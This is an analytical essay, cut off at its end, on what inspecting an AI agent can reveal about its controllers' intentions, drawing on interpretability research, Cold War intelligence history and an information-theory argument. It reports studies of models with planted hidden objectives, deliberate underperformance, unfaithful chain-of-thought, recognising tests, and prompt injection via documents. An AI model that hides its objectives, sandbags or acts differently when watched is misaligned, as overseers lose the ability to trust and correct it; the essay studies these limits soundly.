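# What inspecting an AI agent can and cannot show about the intentions of the people who control it

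## AI agents, their controllers and what an inspection examines

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, with little further instruction, using tools such as a web browser, a database or the controls of a computer network. Governments and firms have begun to give such agents work that officials and employees used to do. Rivals have never been able to look inside an official's mind to learn his orders, but an agent is software, so outsiders with access can read its files, go through its records and run it in situations of their own making. A rival, though, usually cares less about the agent than about its controllers, the people or bodies that instruct it and can alter, replace or withdraw it. The rival wants to know their intentions, meaning what they plan to do and what they would do if circumstances changed.

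Suppose state A puts an agent in charge of defending its government networks. The agent reads data from thousands of sensors, decides which events are intrusions, and cuts off infected machines before a human analyst could react. State B fears that A is preparing a cyberattack. To reassure B, A lets B's inspectors examine the agent. B wants to learn from the inspection whether A plans to attack.

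Agents of this kind already exist. In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command, the headquarters for the Army's operations in computer networks, set up a task force to develop agents for network roles. The task force trains the agents, tests them in a closed environment and then lets them work on the Army's part of the Defense Department network (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Inspection by a rival is still hypothetical, though legal scholars have begun to consider something like it. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for agents that refuse to break designated treaties, notes that agreements on advanced AI may require intrusive monitoring of how each state instructs and uses its agents, which could expose sensitive information. A real inspection would probably be partial for that reason, but it is still worth asking what an inspection with fuller access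 would show.

### Who controls an agent

The literature calls controllers "principals", a term from the law of agency, where a principal appoints an agent to act on their behalf. That law is built around one principal and one agent. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that AI agents do not fit it because several parties steer the same agent at once. One company trains the model, the neural network at the agent's core, and another may host it. A developer builds the software around it, and a user types the request. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, likewise distinguish between the developer, the deployer who operates the system and offers it to users, and the user who gives it instructions. An agent's principal hierarchy is the ordered set of parties whose instructions it follows.

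A's network-defence agent might have a hierarchy of three controllers. A private firm trained the model and taught it, say, to refuse any action that would disable a hospital. The defence ministry wrote the standing rules, and an operator on the night shift assigns the tasks. If B's inspectors find restraint in this agent, they have to work out which controller it came from. The firm's scruples are little evidence of the ministry's intentions, because the ministry may have bought the model for its price and could buy another. Some instructions in an agent's records may not come from a controller at all. Cheong and colleagues note that third parties can plant instructions in documents that the agent reads.

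### What an inspector can open

Inspectors can directly study a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any input. A large model has billions of them. Inspectors can also run the model and examine its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability. It might reveal what the model has learned to represent, what it tends to do, and whether its training left a lasting bias for or against someone.

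An inspector who reads only an AI agent's weights may learn about its training but will usually not see its current instructions. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, because they hold it even while asleep, whereas a judgement they are making at this moment is occurrent. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) suggests that in a neural network the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations occurrent ones. An agent's current instructions usually start out in neither the weights nor the activations, but in its context, the text the model receives when it runs. They affect the activations only once the model runs.

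A could therefore use the same weights in an agent that defends its own network and in one that breaks into B's. Chan and colleagues point out that instances of one underlying system can have different tools and behave differently because of their prompts. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models in which models promoted payday loans when given standing instructions to do so. Developers can also train purposes into the weights, as they do in experiments described below, so B needs to examine the weights as well as the agent's prompts and tools.

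Context is the easiest layer to read because it is ordinary text. It holds the standing instructions, the current task and any notes loaded by the surrounding software. For A's agent, it might contain a list of networks to protect, a rule about when to counterattack, or a complete ban on interacting with foreign machines. Context is the part of the agent closest to a written order, but it belongs to a single run, and A's operators can write a different one for the next.

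An agent that works for weeks keeps notes in stored memory between runs, and software feeds them back into the context when they seem relevant. B would learn from these notes what tasks the agent had earlier and what information it picked up while doing them. If the notes include a detailed map of B's electricity grid, B has some cause for alarm, although a competent defender also studies the countries that attacks come from.

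Tool permissions set the outer limit of what the agent can do. The US Army's Project Griffin, a pilot programme for network-defence agents, illustrates what B might find. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, the Army's call for bids describes a system that acts through designated security products. Administrators can set and adjust how confident the system must be before it takes a given response, stop pending actions with a master switch, and undo commands. From a list like this, B could learn that the agent has no route to foreign networks, which would be useful to know. B would also learn that administrators can change the settings by hand.

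Logs record the inputs an agent has received and the outputs and commands it has sent. Project Griffin requires an audit trail of every action. How complete a log is depends on who keeps it. Chan and colleagues explain that the deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, while the provider of an outside tool sees only the requests that reach that tool, and that a deployer may decide not to store inputs at all. Logs can show B that the agent has never probed a foreign machine, but it is disputed whether they are also evidence about the people who gave the orders.

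Many current models also write out their reasoning in plain language before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It can show why an agent did something, while a log shows only what it did. For example, an agent that scans a range of network addresses may be looking for an intruder or for a target, and its reasoning might show which. The text explains the action only to the extent that it matches the computation that produced it.

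Finally, inspectors can test behaviour. B's team can stage an intrusion, or forge an order to retaliate, and count how often the agent strikes back. A test can cover situations that have not yet come up and so are not in the records, such as a war. It shows how often the agent would carry out such an order if given one, but not whether anyone will give it, which depends on A.

### How well inspection works at present

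Researchers test how well inspection works with "auditing games", in which one group trains a model to have a concealed objective and other groups, who do not know what it is, try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found the objective. In another game that year, access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify those that underperformed on purpose.

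Games with human auditors are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. *AuditBench* therefore has an AI agent audit 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that the model does not disclose when asked. One of these behaviours is close to B's worry: a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. The agent succeeds if any of up to ten guesses is right. Using only conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which uses a second model to produce many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the audited models had been trained to have their behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

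Tools that read the model's internals did worse than the best tools that only feed it text. On the easiest group they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models with the more robust training against disclosure they lowered it by three to four points. This should lower B's expectations, since access to the internals is what distinguishes opening an agent from talking to it. The averages also hide uneven results. One planted behaviour appeared only towards employees of a particular company. Conversation alone rarely exposed it and no internal tool helped, but one text-based tool found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Inspectors may therefore find a disposition towards one particular party, such as B, only if they happen to use the right tool.

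Methods for reading a model's internals are improving from a low base. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models, called oracles, trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On a test in which the target model keeps a word secret, an oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands of how they do it. They leave open whether present methods suffice for the failures that matter most to safety.

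An inspection may also show that a concept is active in a model without showing what the model is doing with it, and better instruments alone would not solve this problem. Chalmers observes that the concepts "kill" and "humans" might belong to an instruction to kill or to a prohibition on killing, and that a represented outcome might be a goal or only a belief about the world. The problem is acute for a network-defence agent because the concept of a cyberattack will be active in it all day.

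It is hard to say how far the numbers from auditing games apply to an inspection between states. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrowly planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge diffusely in training, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's measured benefit extends to behaviours that nobody planted. On the other hand, their auditor was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working within a fixed limit on text, and a state would commit more resources. The figures are best taken as a reason not to treat a clean report as proof that an agent has no hidden behaviours.

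To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question that favours one answer. They then take the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and count how often the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that earlier work in 2025 found low rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own experiment, which used 498 questions and 12 models with publicly available weights, found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also varied with the type of hint. Some hints appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, and these are perhaps the closest in the experiment to a controller's wishes. When they changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention them in 46% of cases.

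These percentages are less precise than they look, because three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 points apart. Despite this uncertainty, B's inspectors should insist on seeing the reasoning itself and not accept the agent's reports, because a keyword count found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Reasoning that leaves things out can still be useful for monitoring, as other researchers whom Young cites have argued.

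OpenAI states in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the new model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which evaluators told the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI found the model better behaved overall. Even so, the company concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) they feared that the model's design would set a precedent and eventually lead to models whose reasoning steps no human can read.

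Models can often tell a test from real use, which weakens tests of behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models classify transcripts as one or the other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the four open-source models scored around 0.8, and the leading commercial models also scored well above chance. Sometimes a model's own text shows that it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a figure of roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts in one alignment evaluation. In at least one case, recounted in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model for this reason.

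It is less clear that recognising a test changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) collects evidence on both sides. In some experiments, strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of testing changed its behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. In others, adding or removing the model's written remark that this looked like a test had at most a small effect. But the remark is only the visible part of recognition, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which reports the same weak effect, still calls such awareness the blind spot of any behavioural instrument. B would have to discount a peaceful test result, but nobody can yet say by how much.

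### What a perfect inspection could miss

Suppose researchers solve all of these problems. B's inspectors understand every weight and have the agent's full context, notes, permissions and unbroken logs. The agent's written reasoning is faithful, and it acts the same under test as in service. Suppose also that the agent they examined is the one A uses. B then knows how this agent, in its current state, would respond to any situation. B might still not know A's plans, fallback options or willingness to redeploy.

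A may never have given its agent any information about its plans. If the general staff intends to attack in the spring, it has no need to include this in the instructions for the software that guards the ministry's mail servers, and ordinary secrecy is a reason not to. Some plans do leave traces in an agent, for instance in a task that makes sense only as preparation for war, but others are recorded only in locked-away documents or known only to a few people.

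A fallback option is a course of action that controllers keep ready outside the inspected agent. It could be a second agent, a team of human hackers, or something that doesn't involve computers. Such options are ordinary, and US Army Cyber Command is again an example. Its commander said that it applies agents to missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network" (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports, from documents for contractors, that the command also runs a separate programme for offensive agents. It is unknown whether that programme has produced a working tool, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). A foreign inspector could examine every defensive agent in the Army without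 finding the offensive programme.

Redeployment means replacing, retraining or re-instructing an agent after someone has inspected it. A can do this without bad faith. Lawrence reports that Cyber Command's staff check their agents' work daily and retrain them where they see a need, and that the commander said the command is asking how to reduce the guardrails step by step as experience grows. Such maintenance could remove, within weeks, a restraint that B had carefully verified. B would therefore want to know under what circumstances A would change the agent, and how fast, though the people who would decide may not have thought about it yet.

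## The Cold War problem of reading a rival state's intentions

Governments worried about rivals' hidden plans, options held in reserve and sudden changes of course long before they had AI agents. For four decades, American and Soviet officials tried to work out each other's intentions, and they became much better at counting weapons than at working out plans. Much of the theory about states' intentions grew out of that experience.

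### What satellites could settle

In the late 1950s American intelligence could not count Soviet missiles. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on the subject, recalls a December 1957 estimate that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. In 1961 it actually had four. The agencies had little information and filled the gaps with worst-case assumptions, which they considered prudent. Satellite photographs taken during 1961 ended the scare over a "missile gap".

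Satellites worked for monitoring missile forces because silos are large, stay in one place, and look different from civilian buildings. Daley (2026) gives this explanation in *Proving the Negative*, drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Biological weapons are much harder to monitor, since a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a weapon.

A camera could photograph a missile in its silo, but a plan to use the missile may exist only in the minds of a few people, who can keep quiet about it or change it overnight. In a November 1950 national estimate, US intelligence agencies admitted that they could not determine when Soviet leaders would decide on a general war. A month later, in another estimate, they raised the possibility that Soviet leaders had already decided. By January 1952 the agencies thought a deliberate attack that year unlikely.

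Estimates of Soviet capabilities and intentions also depended on each other. To predict how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in four years, analysts had to guess how hard its leaders meant to push production. Garthoff lists this among the uncertainties behind the missile gap. Satellites established how many missiles existed, but not how many the Soviet leaders wanted or what they wanted them for.

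### Why the answer mattered

A state that misjudges a rival's intentions may choose a policy that makes war more likely. In a 1976 book, the political scientist Robert Jervis described this danger using two models of how conflicts start. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching note *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises them. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival, expecting the rival to behave better. The rival instead becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first state then concludes that it was too mild, and the two can end up at war over minor differences. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions because it expects them to improve the rival's behaviour, but the rival sees them as weakness and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the rival does not believe it and goes too far.

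The models imply opposite policies. Conciliation is safer if the rival is mainly afraid, and firmness if it is out for conquest. According to the note, a government choosing between them needs to know above all whether the rival is an aggressor with larger aims than it admits, and also whether the rival sees itself as an aggressor. Some aggressors believe they are only defending themselves, and firmness may provoke them just as it would a frightened state.

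Jervis (1988) points out in *War and Misperception* that states have gone to war both after overestimating a rival's hostility and after underestimating it. The British politicians who appeased Hitler misread him completely. Jervis adds that their opponents judged him better but did not see that only a war could stop him. Before 1914, two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, argued over what Germany wanted, and Jervis thinks it is still uncertain whether the view that came to guide British policy was correct.

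Misperception may not be the whole explanation. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of. One of Van Evera's types begins when a state takes measures for its own security, knowing that they also threaten others.

### Two reasons why rational states fight

Much depends on a rival's intentions, but a government cannot learn them just by asking. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why, and also why a truthful answer would sometimes not be enough.

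Fearon starts from the fact that war is costly. Suppose two states, a challenger and a defender, dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. The challenger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. On average, war would leave the challenger with 50 and the defender with 30. Any division that gives the challenger between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting. Fearon asks what could prevent two rational governments from agreeing on such a division. He finds the idea that some things cannot be divided unconvincing as a general explanation, which leaves two mechanisms.

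One cause of war is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose the challenger does not know how much the defender minds the losses of war. A reluctant defender, who counts those losses as 10, would let the challenger take up to 70. A determined one, who counts them as only 2, would fight over anything above 62. The challenger can safely take 62. If it takes 70, it does better against a reluctant defender but ends up in a war, worth only 50 to it, against a determined one. Taking 70 is the better bet if the challenger thinks the defender is more than 60% likely to be reluctant. It may therefore knowingly accept a risk of almost 40% of a war that the two sides would have avoided with full information. Powell (2006) describes this kind of problem as a trade-off between risk and return.

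The defender could announce that it is determined, but a reluctant defender would say the same, so the challenger learns nothing from the announcement. Game theorists call a player's hidden characteristic its type, and they call it pooling when different types act alike, as the two types of defender do here. Fearon's main exception is an announcement that is costly to make, such as one backed by mobilising troops.

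Fearon's chief example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Germany's leaders knew that Russia would have reason to say this even if it were bluffing, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how firmly Germany stood behind Austria because he did not want to look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need to warn Germany more strongly until 29 July, when backing down had become much harder.

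The other mechanism is an inability to commit. Two states may know everything about each other and still fail to make a deal, because one of them would have an incentive to break it. Suppose the challenger is growing stronger and in ten years would have a 90% chance of winning a war. It promises today never to ask for more than its present share. The defender may believe the promise is sincere but still be unable to rely on it, because in ten years the challenger could demand far more and no higher authority would stop it. The defender may therefore prefer to fight now, while its chances are better. Fearon argues that preventive wars come from this inability to make binding promises, not from the growth of a rival's power alone.

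The two problems also have different remedies. Information can solve the first, because if a determined defender could prove its determination, the challenger would take 62 and there would be no war. Information would do little to solve the second. Even if the growing state could prove that its wishes were peaceful, its neighbour would still need an arrangement that prevents or penalises later demands.

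### Team B

By the mid-1970s the United States had good information about Soviet missile numbers, but its experts still disagreed about what the missiles were for. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed intelligence agencies were underestimating the Soviet build-up. In 1976 it persuaded George Bush, then director of central intelligence, to let outsiders examine the data behind that year's national estimate. Two of the three outside panels dealt with technical questions. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet objectives and is the panel people usually mean by "Team B".

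In the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), the panel described its task as determining whether a good case could be made that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the official estimate held. This is a different question from which reading was most likely. The panel did find such a case. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who sympathised with the panel, summarised its view as that the Soviets intended to surpass the United States in strategic arms and were already doing so. According to Senator Malcolm Wallop, another sympathiser, the official analysts said only that the Soviets might be seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, without being sure it would work.

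Wallop attributed the disagreement to the standard each side applied. American planning rested on mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each country deters the other by being able to destroy it even after being attacked. Wallop argued that the official analysts judged Soviet forces by this doctrine, while Soviet military writers had rejected it and held that nuclear wars, like other wars, have winners. A large missile force looks more threatening if its owners think they can win a nuclear war with it. The number of missiles is the same under either standard, so a better count would not have settled the dispute.

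In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the A-B Team exercise had gone well on technical questions, where outsiders and official analysts learned from each other. It found little give and take on Soviet objectives, and concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outside panel's conclusion. In a separate statement attached to the report, Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Senator Moynihan replied in his own statement that a panel meant to test the official view should naturally consist of people who doubted it.

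A panel chosen in this way cannot show that the evidence supported both readings equally well, but neither side could point to anything in the shared data that the other had to accept as decisive. The committee declined to judge who was right about the Soviet Union, and Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is true. Past errors were no guide either, because the agencies had expected far too many missiles around 1960 and then, in Wallop's account, spent ten years underestimating the Soviet build-up.

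### Three inspections or seven

Arms-control negotiators could make progress without determining what the other side ultimately wanted, because they were trying to limit what it did. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the American government wanted seven.

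According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not seismologists' figures, and the technical facts left room for argument. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed how well this might work, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Each visit was also an opportunity for espionage. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspection.

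If the two sides had agreed on five inspections, an inspector at the site of a tremor could have established whether it was an earthquake or a bomb. She might also have learned something about a bomb's design. She would not have learned whether Soviet leaders wanted better warheads to deter an attack or to launch one, but the treaty did not require anyone to know that. A government could have fully complied with a complete test ban while planning a war with the weapons it already had. The ban would still have helped that government's rivals by restricting what it could do, whatever it intended.

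### Rosato and his critics

Political scientists still disagree about whether states can get any further than this. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argues that great powers cannot reach confident conclusions about one another's intentions, so competition will remain the norm. He gives the steps of the argument in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 International Security policy brief. By intentions he means a state's plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know these plans. They want to keep them secret and can lie if pressed, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

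Some of that evidence concerns a state's domestic character. Rosato argues that even a state that seeks only security might try to eliminate its rivals to get it. Historians still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination, even with the archives open. Shared ideology does not reassure him either, since he counts Germany and four of the powers it fought in the First World War as liberal. He also thinks democratic leaders can use their authority and access to information to bypass a peaceful public.

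Other evidence comes from a state's behaviour. A state could signal peaceful aims by disarming, but great powers rarely do so because it would leave them vulnerable. It could buy only defensive weapons, but the delegates at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive. It could join institutions that forbid aggression, but powerful states break those institutions' rules. Its past conduct is a guide only if the same leaders still face the same situation. Aggressive states also have reason to look peaceful, and peaceful states may want to look dangerous to deter attack.

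Rosato considers all this minor compared with the problem of future intentions. Even if a state could read a rival's present plans with confidence, new leaders might take over or the current ones might change their minds. This resembles Fearon's commitment problem, because knowing what a rival wants today does not remove the danger it may pose later.

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Each had already defended one of the sources of evidence that Rosato rejects. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) cites Kydd's earlier work for the view that observers can learn from actions that use up a state's resources or restrict its later choices, and Glaser's for the view that they can learn from changes in its armaments. Haas is known for arguing that leaders judge other states by how far their ideologies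 differ, and Owen for arguing that liberal democracies recognise and trust one another.

Defenders of these positions have some good answers to Rosato. Great powers rarely disarm, but a large cut is still strong evidence of peaceful intentions if an aggressive state would almost never give up the forces it needs for an attack. Rosato also says that democracies are no more peaceful than other states, but Owen's claim is about how democracies treat each other. Rosato's counterexample depends on counting the Kaiser's Germany as liberal, which many historians would not do.

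*Against Optimism*, a chapter in Rosato's 2021 book, addresses the further argument that several weak clues may together make a reliable one. This works only if the clues are independent. Suppose an observer thinks a rival equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, and then sees an act that peaceful states perform twice as often as aggressive ones. The probability that the rival is peaceful rises from 50% to 67%. A second independent clue of the same strength raises it to 80%, and a third to 89%. But an aggressive government that fakes one clue will probably fake the others as well, and then the second and third add very little.

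Much of the dispute depends on how sure a state needs to be. Rosato asks whether it can be confident, and a 67% chance that a rival's intentions are peaceful is too low for confidence if the remaining third includes invasion. But governments usually make smaller decisions than whether to trust a rival completely or mobilise fully, such as whether to build ten more submarines or postpone an exercise. A modest change in the odds may be enough for those decisions. Rosato seems to be right that certainty is out of reach, but that doesn't mean evidence about intentions is useless.

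### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

Most of this debate concerns what a careful observer could learn, but Yarhi-Milo studied what real observers paid attention to. She used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine three cases: American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency, American views of it during Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

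Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's weapons, which they had the staff and expertise to track, while leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders. Leaders sometimes ignored costly signals. A leader who already distrusts a rival may dismiss a troop withdrawal as a trick or a way to save money, while a more trusting colleague sees it as proof of good faith. Yarhi-Milo told Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that leaders also often disregarded their own experts' assessments.

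She did not try to establish whether the assessments were correct, so her findings do not show which indicator works best. They count against any theory in which a costly enough signal reliably convinces its audience. They are also discouraging for anyone who hopes to reassure a rival with technical evidence, whether from a missile site or an AI agent, because leaders tend to neglect dry and abstract information even when it is reliable.

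### Whether there is an intention to find

The argument so far depends on each state having an intention, whether or not its rivals can discover it. Fearon acknowledges this assumption, treating each state as a single rational actor and noting that his explanations are about such actors. Rosato implies the same when he says that only states know their own intentions. But governments contain ministers, generals and parties who want different things. If half of a cabinet would fight over a disputed island and half would not, the state may have no plan for the island until a crisis forces a decision, and that decision may depend on which ministers are present.

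Jervis thinks that a state's intentions may be impossible to determine even after the event, with every relevant record open. The records may be incomplete or misleading, or they may accurately describe people who had not made up their minds. Similarly, Jervis says that leaders' perceptions are sometimes vague at first and take shape only later, to fit what the leaders have already done.

Intentions may also depend on what the observer does. Garthoff criticises American analysts for treating Soviet intentions as a given that they only had to estimate. They hardly ever considered that Soviet plans might be partly a reaction to American policy. If they were, an alarming estimate could lead the United States to build more weapons. This could make Soviet leaders more hostile, and the estimate more accurate than when it was written.

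Some intentions are definite, but a state may have a settled plan only for the situation it expects. In July 1914 Germany's leaders secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia, and a spy with the right documents could have found this out. The same spy might not have been able to find out what Germany would do if Britain entered the war, because German leaders expected Britain to stay neutral.

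Many intentions are probably conditional. Yarhi-Milo describes opportunistic states, which would like more power and may have plans for seizing it, but hold back while they expect to lose too much by trying. In a current dispute about China, the political scientists David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan read official Chinese statements as evidence that the country's intentions have stayed the same. Their critics reply, in *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (2026), that even if Beijing's goals are unchanged, it has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown. If so, an observer who correctly identified China's goals could still mispredict its actions.

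When a government has not settled its intentions, a rival has no hidden plan to discover, but it can still study how the government would reach a decision: who has to agree, who can be overruled, and who is likely to be in office next year. Much of this is public. Rosato would answer that determined leaders find ways around the people who are supposed to restrain them, so the value of this knowledge depends on how well a state's rules bind its leaders.

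## The case that controllers' intentions stay hidden

Controllers decide what goes into an AI agent, the argument goes, so those with something to hide can leave it out. Inspectors who hope to find the controllers' intentions among the agent's orders may therefore not find them, even though an agent, unlike a missile silo, does contain orders.

### The argument step by step

Suppose state B inspects state A's network-defence agent and the inspection is perfect. The argument then goes as follows:

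1. An agent can disclose only what has reached it, through its training, its instructions, its notes or the data it handles, plus whatever it can work out from these.
2. Its controllers largely choose what reaches it.
3. Controllers who plan an attack will give an innocent task to any agent that they expect inspectors to see, and will keep the plan elsewhere.
4. Controllers who plan no attack will also give it an innocent task, because defending the network is all they want from it.
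5. Both kinds of controllers therefore produce a clean inspection, and state B cannot tell from it which kind it faces.

The idea that hostile and peaceful governments may act alike comes from Fearon's account of war, where it is called pooling. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply similar reasoning to advanced AI. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a very powerful AI system to threaten their survival, and they warn that an aggressive government could feign restraint until it had such a system and then break its word. They discuss signals such as public promises, not the inspection of agents. An honest and obedient agent can also belong to a government that means harm. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents aligned with different parties can still come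 into conflict if those parties' interests diverge.

Controllers do not choose everything that reaches an agent. If state A's agent guards the ministry's mail servers, it might come across an email about the spring offensive. A task can also hint at its purpose, though experiments are needed to learn how much a vague instruction reveals. But to hide their intentions, controllers only have to keep incriminating information from the agent, which is easy if the agent can do its job without it.

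### The most that an inspection can tell

Information theory, the mathematics of how much an observer can learn about one thing from another, makes the argument exact. Let T be the controllers' intentions, or type; A the agent as they have set it up, including its weights, context, notes and permissions; and S the inspection result. In formulas, A means the agent, not the state.

I(T;A) is the mutual information between the intentions and the agent. It measures how much, on average, learning everything about the agent would reduce someone's uncertainty about the intentions. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. I(T;A) is zero if the agent would be the same whatever its controllers intended. I(T;S) is the mutual information between the intentions and the inspection result.

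Now assume that the intentions affect the inspection result only through the agent. Chance may also play a part, for instance in which tests the inspectors happen to run. Then:

I(T;S) ≤ I(T;A)

An inspection, in other words, carries no more information about the controllers' intentions than the agent does. To see why, consider how much the agent and the inspection result together reveal about the intentions. One can count the agent's contribution first and then whatever the result adds, or the other way round, and the total must be the same:

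I(T;A) + I(T;S|A) = I(T;S) + I(T;A|S)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(T;S|A) is what the result adds about the intentions for someone who already knows everything about the agent. This term is zero by assumption. The last term, I(T;A|S), is the information about the intentions that the agent contains but the inspectors missed. This term cannot be negative, so I(T;S) cannot be larger than I(T;A), which is known as the data-processing inequality.

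Better interpretability tools reduce what the inspectors miss. A perfect tool would reduce it to zero and make the two sides of the inequality equal. But no tool can raise I(T;A), because its value depends on how differently restrained and aggressive controllers set up their agents. If both kinds of controller set up their agents identically, state B will learn nothing about which kind it faces, even from a perfect inspection.

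The inequality applies only if inspectors learn about the controllers' intentions solely through the agent, which may not be true. Inspectors also deal with people, and a ministry that keeps postponing the visit or refuses to open one server room may reveal something about its intentions. The inequality does not limit what inspectors can learn from this behavior.

### A worked example

Suppose state B thinks there is a 30% chance that state A's controllers are aggressive. Restrained controllers always install an agent that can only defend, while aggressive controllers sometimes install one that can also attack. The inspectors never make a mistake. What should state B think if they find that the agent can only defend?

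Of 1,000 such states, 300 might be aggressive and 700 restrained. If aggressive controllers install a defence-only agent half the time, 150 of them pass the inspection, along with all 700 restrained ones. Aggressive controllers then account for 150 of the 850 clean inspections, or about 18%. The table gives the share if controllers install such agents more or less often.

| How often aggressive controllers install a defence-only agent | Aggressive states among those with a clean inspection | Chance of aggression after a clean inspection | Information from inspecting, on average |
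|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 0 bits |
| Half the time | 150 of 850 | 18% | 0.31 bits |
| One time in ten | 30 of 730 | 4% | 0.70 bits |
| Never | 0 of 700 | 0% | 0.88 bits |

State B's initial uncertainty is 0.88 bits, so in the last case the inspection removes all of it. In the first case, which is the one the argument is about, state B still thinks there is a 30% chance of aggression after a perfect inspection.

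The tools' imperfections matter less than one might expect. Suppose aggressive controllers install a defence-only agent half the time, and inspectors recognise an offensive agent in only 58% of cases, the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*. If inspectors find no offensive agent, the chance that the controllers are aggressive falls from 30% to 23%. With perfect tools, it would fall to 18%. If aggressive controllers always install a defence-only agent, the chance stays at 30% with either set of tools.

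A clean inspection could even make it slightly more likely that a government is aggressive. Governments often keep offensive cyber tools to deter attack, and Rosato notes that peaceful states may want to look dangerous. Suppose that, of 700 restrained governments and 300 aggressive ones, a fifth of the restrained governments let inspectors find an offensive agent, while every aggressive government hides its own. Then 560 restrained governments and 300 aggressive ones have clean inspections, and the chance that a government with a clean inspection is aggressive is 35%, up from 30% before the inspection.

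No state has carried out an inspection like this, so nobody knows which row of the table is closest to reality. The answer depends on how often aggressive controllers would imitate restrained ones, which in turn depends on what they would have to give up to do so.

### Two embassies in Washington

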